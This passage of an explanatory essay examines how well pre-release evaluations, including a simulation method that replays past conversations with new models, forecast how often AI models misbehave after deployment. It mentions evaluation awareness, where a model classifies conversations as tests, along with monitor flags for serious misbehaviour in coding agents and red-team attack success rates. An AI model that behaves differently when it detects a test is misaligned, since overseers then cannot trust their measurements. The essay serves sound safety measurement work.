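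The environment caused the largest errors. Without its effect, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Williams and colleagues suspect the main fault was software that generated answers differently from the production system, and they have since corrected it. This is encouraging for forecasting, because a developer can fix its own software more easily than it can predict its users. But it also means an evaluation can use exactly the right prompts and still be wrong by a factor of 21.

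Older conversations make forecasts worse. When Williams and colleagues replaced the recent conversations with WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. A companion study, *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026), found a correlation of 0.65 between WildChat rates and real ones. The errors were about 37 times larger for the misbehaviour most closely tied to agents, which WildChat's short conversations hardly cover.

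#### Agents, awareness and rare failures

Simulating an agent is harder because it reads files, runs programs and changes things as it works. The researchers used another model to imitate the tools' responses, giving it access to the original session and a copy of the code. They tried this on about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI employees used a coding agent. When a GPT-5.4 judge was shown a real and a simulated session and asked which was real, it chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to chance. When the tool model didn't have the original session and code, the judge chose the simulated one only 11.6% of the time. This is good evidence that the simulations are realistic, but simulated sessions can look real to a judge and still contain a rare failure too often or too seldom.

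Deployment Simulation largely avoids evaluation awareness. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of simulated conversations and 5.4% of real ones as tests.

Simulating deployment with old conversations does not avoid the problem of rare failures. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that occurs once in ten million conversations. A simulation of a million conversations would have less than a 10% chance of containing one, but a billion real conversations would contain about 100. OpenAI says its experiments can't be expected to measure behaviour rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages. Rare-event sampling might lower that limit, but it wouldn't help with failures that old conversations can't trigger, such as those that depend on a new tool.

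We also learn little about determined attackers from this method, because it fixes everything the user wrote before the new model's answer. Nobody can try again after a refusal or look for the new model's weak points. The results show that ordinary traffic can predict later ordinary traffic, with some large misses, but not that a red team's success rate can predict what attackers will achieve.

No independent replication or detailed criticism seems to have appeared, and outsiders can't repeat the main test because the conversations are private. OpenAI still uses the method. For GPT-5.5, it warned of "significant biases" in some estimates, which it found by comparing GPT-5.4's simulated and real rates. For GPT-6 Astra, it simulated more than 54,000 internal coding tasks and found about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as for GPT-5.6 Sol. Comparing two models this way is safer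 than forecasting an absolute rate, because a flaw that affects both equally cancels out.

### A broken assumption or a rule that doesn't extend

A forecast can fail because deployment differs from the evaluation. Even when the two are exactly alike, it can fail because the forecaster has extended a rule to sample sizes where they wouldn't accept its implications.

In the earlier example, the red team had 10 successes in 1,000 attempts. For another 1,000, Ann put the chance of a clean run at about 1 in 23,000, while continued frequency matching gave about 1 in 1,050. If the attempts are exchangeable, that disagreement comes entirely from the two rules. But if real attackers succeed only a fifth as often as the red team, their success rate is 0.2% and the chance of a clean run is about 13.5%. Both forecasts are then too low by a factor of more than 100, and switching rules would hardly have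 helped either forecaster.

The two errors need different checks. Forecasters can detect a difference between evaluation and deployment from data, as Williams and colleagues did when they simulated a model that was already in use, but not by running more attempts under the same artificial conditions. Detecting a rule that doesn't extend to the whole deployment takes no new data. The forecaster works out what the rule implies at that scale and finds it unbelievable. A more realistic evaluation won't fix such a rule.

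Deployment Simulation tested almost only the first of these errors. Its forecasts for GPT-5.4 extrapolated from about 200,000 conversations to about 700,000, only 3.5 times as many. They were also forecasts of rates, not of the chance of a run with no failures. Its successes are therefore no evidence that anyone can extrapolate from a thousand attacks to a billion.

A developer could try to correct for the difference by treating evaluation and deployment as separate groups, as partial exchangeability allows, and learning from past releases how their failure rates are related. The estimates from Challenging Prompts were made this way. For non-violent wrongdoing, they gave 0.7 failures per 100,000 answers when the real rate was 11.4. The correction assumes that the next release will resemble earlier ones, so the releases also have to be roughly exchangeable. The sample here had three releases.
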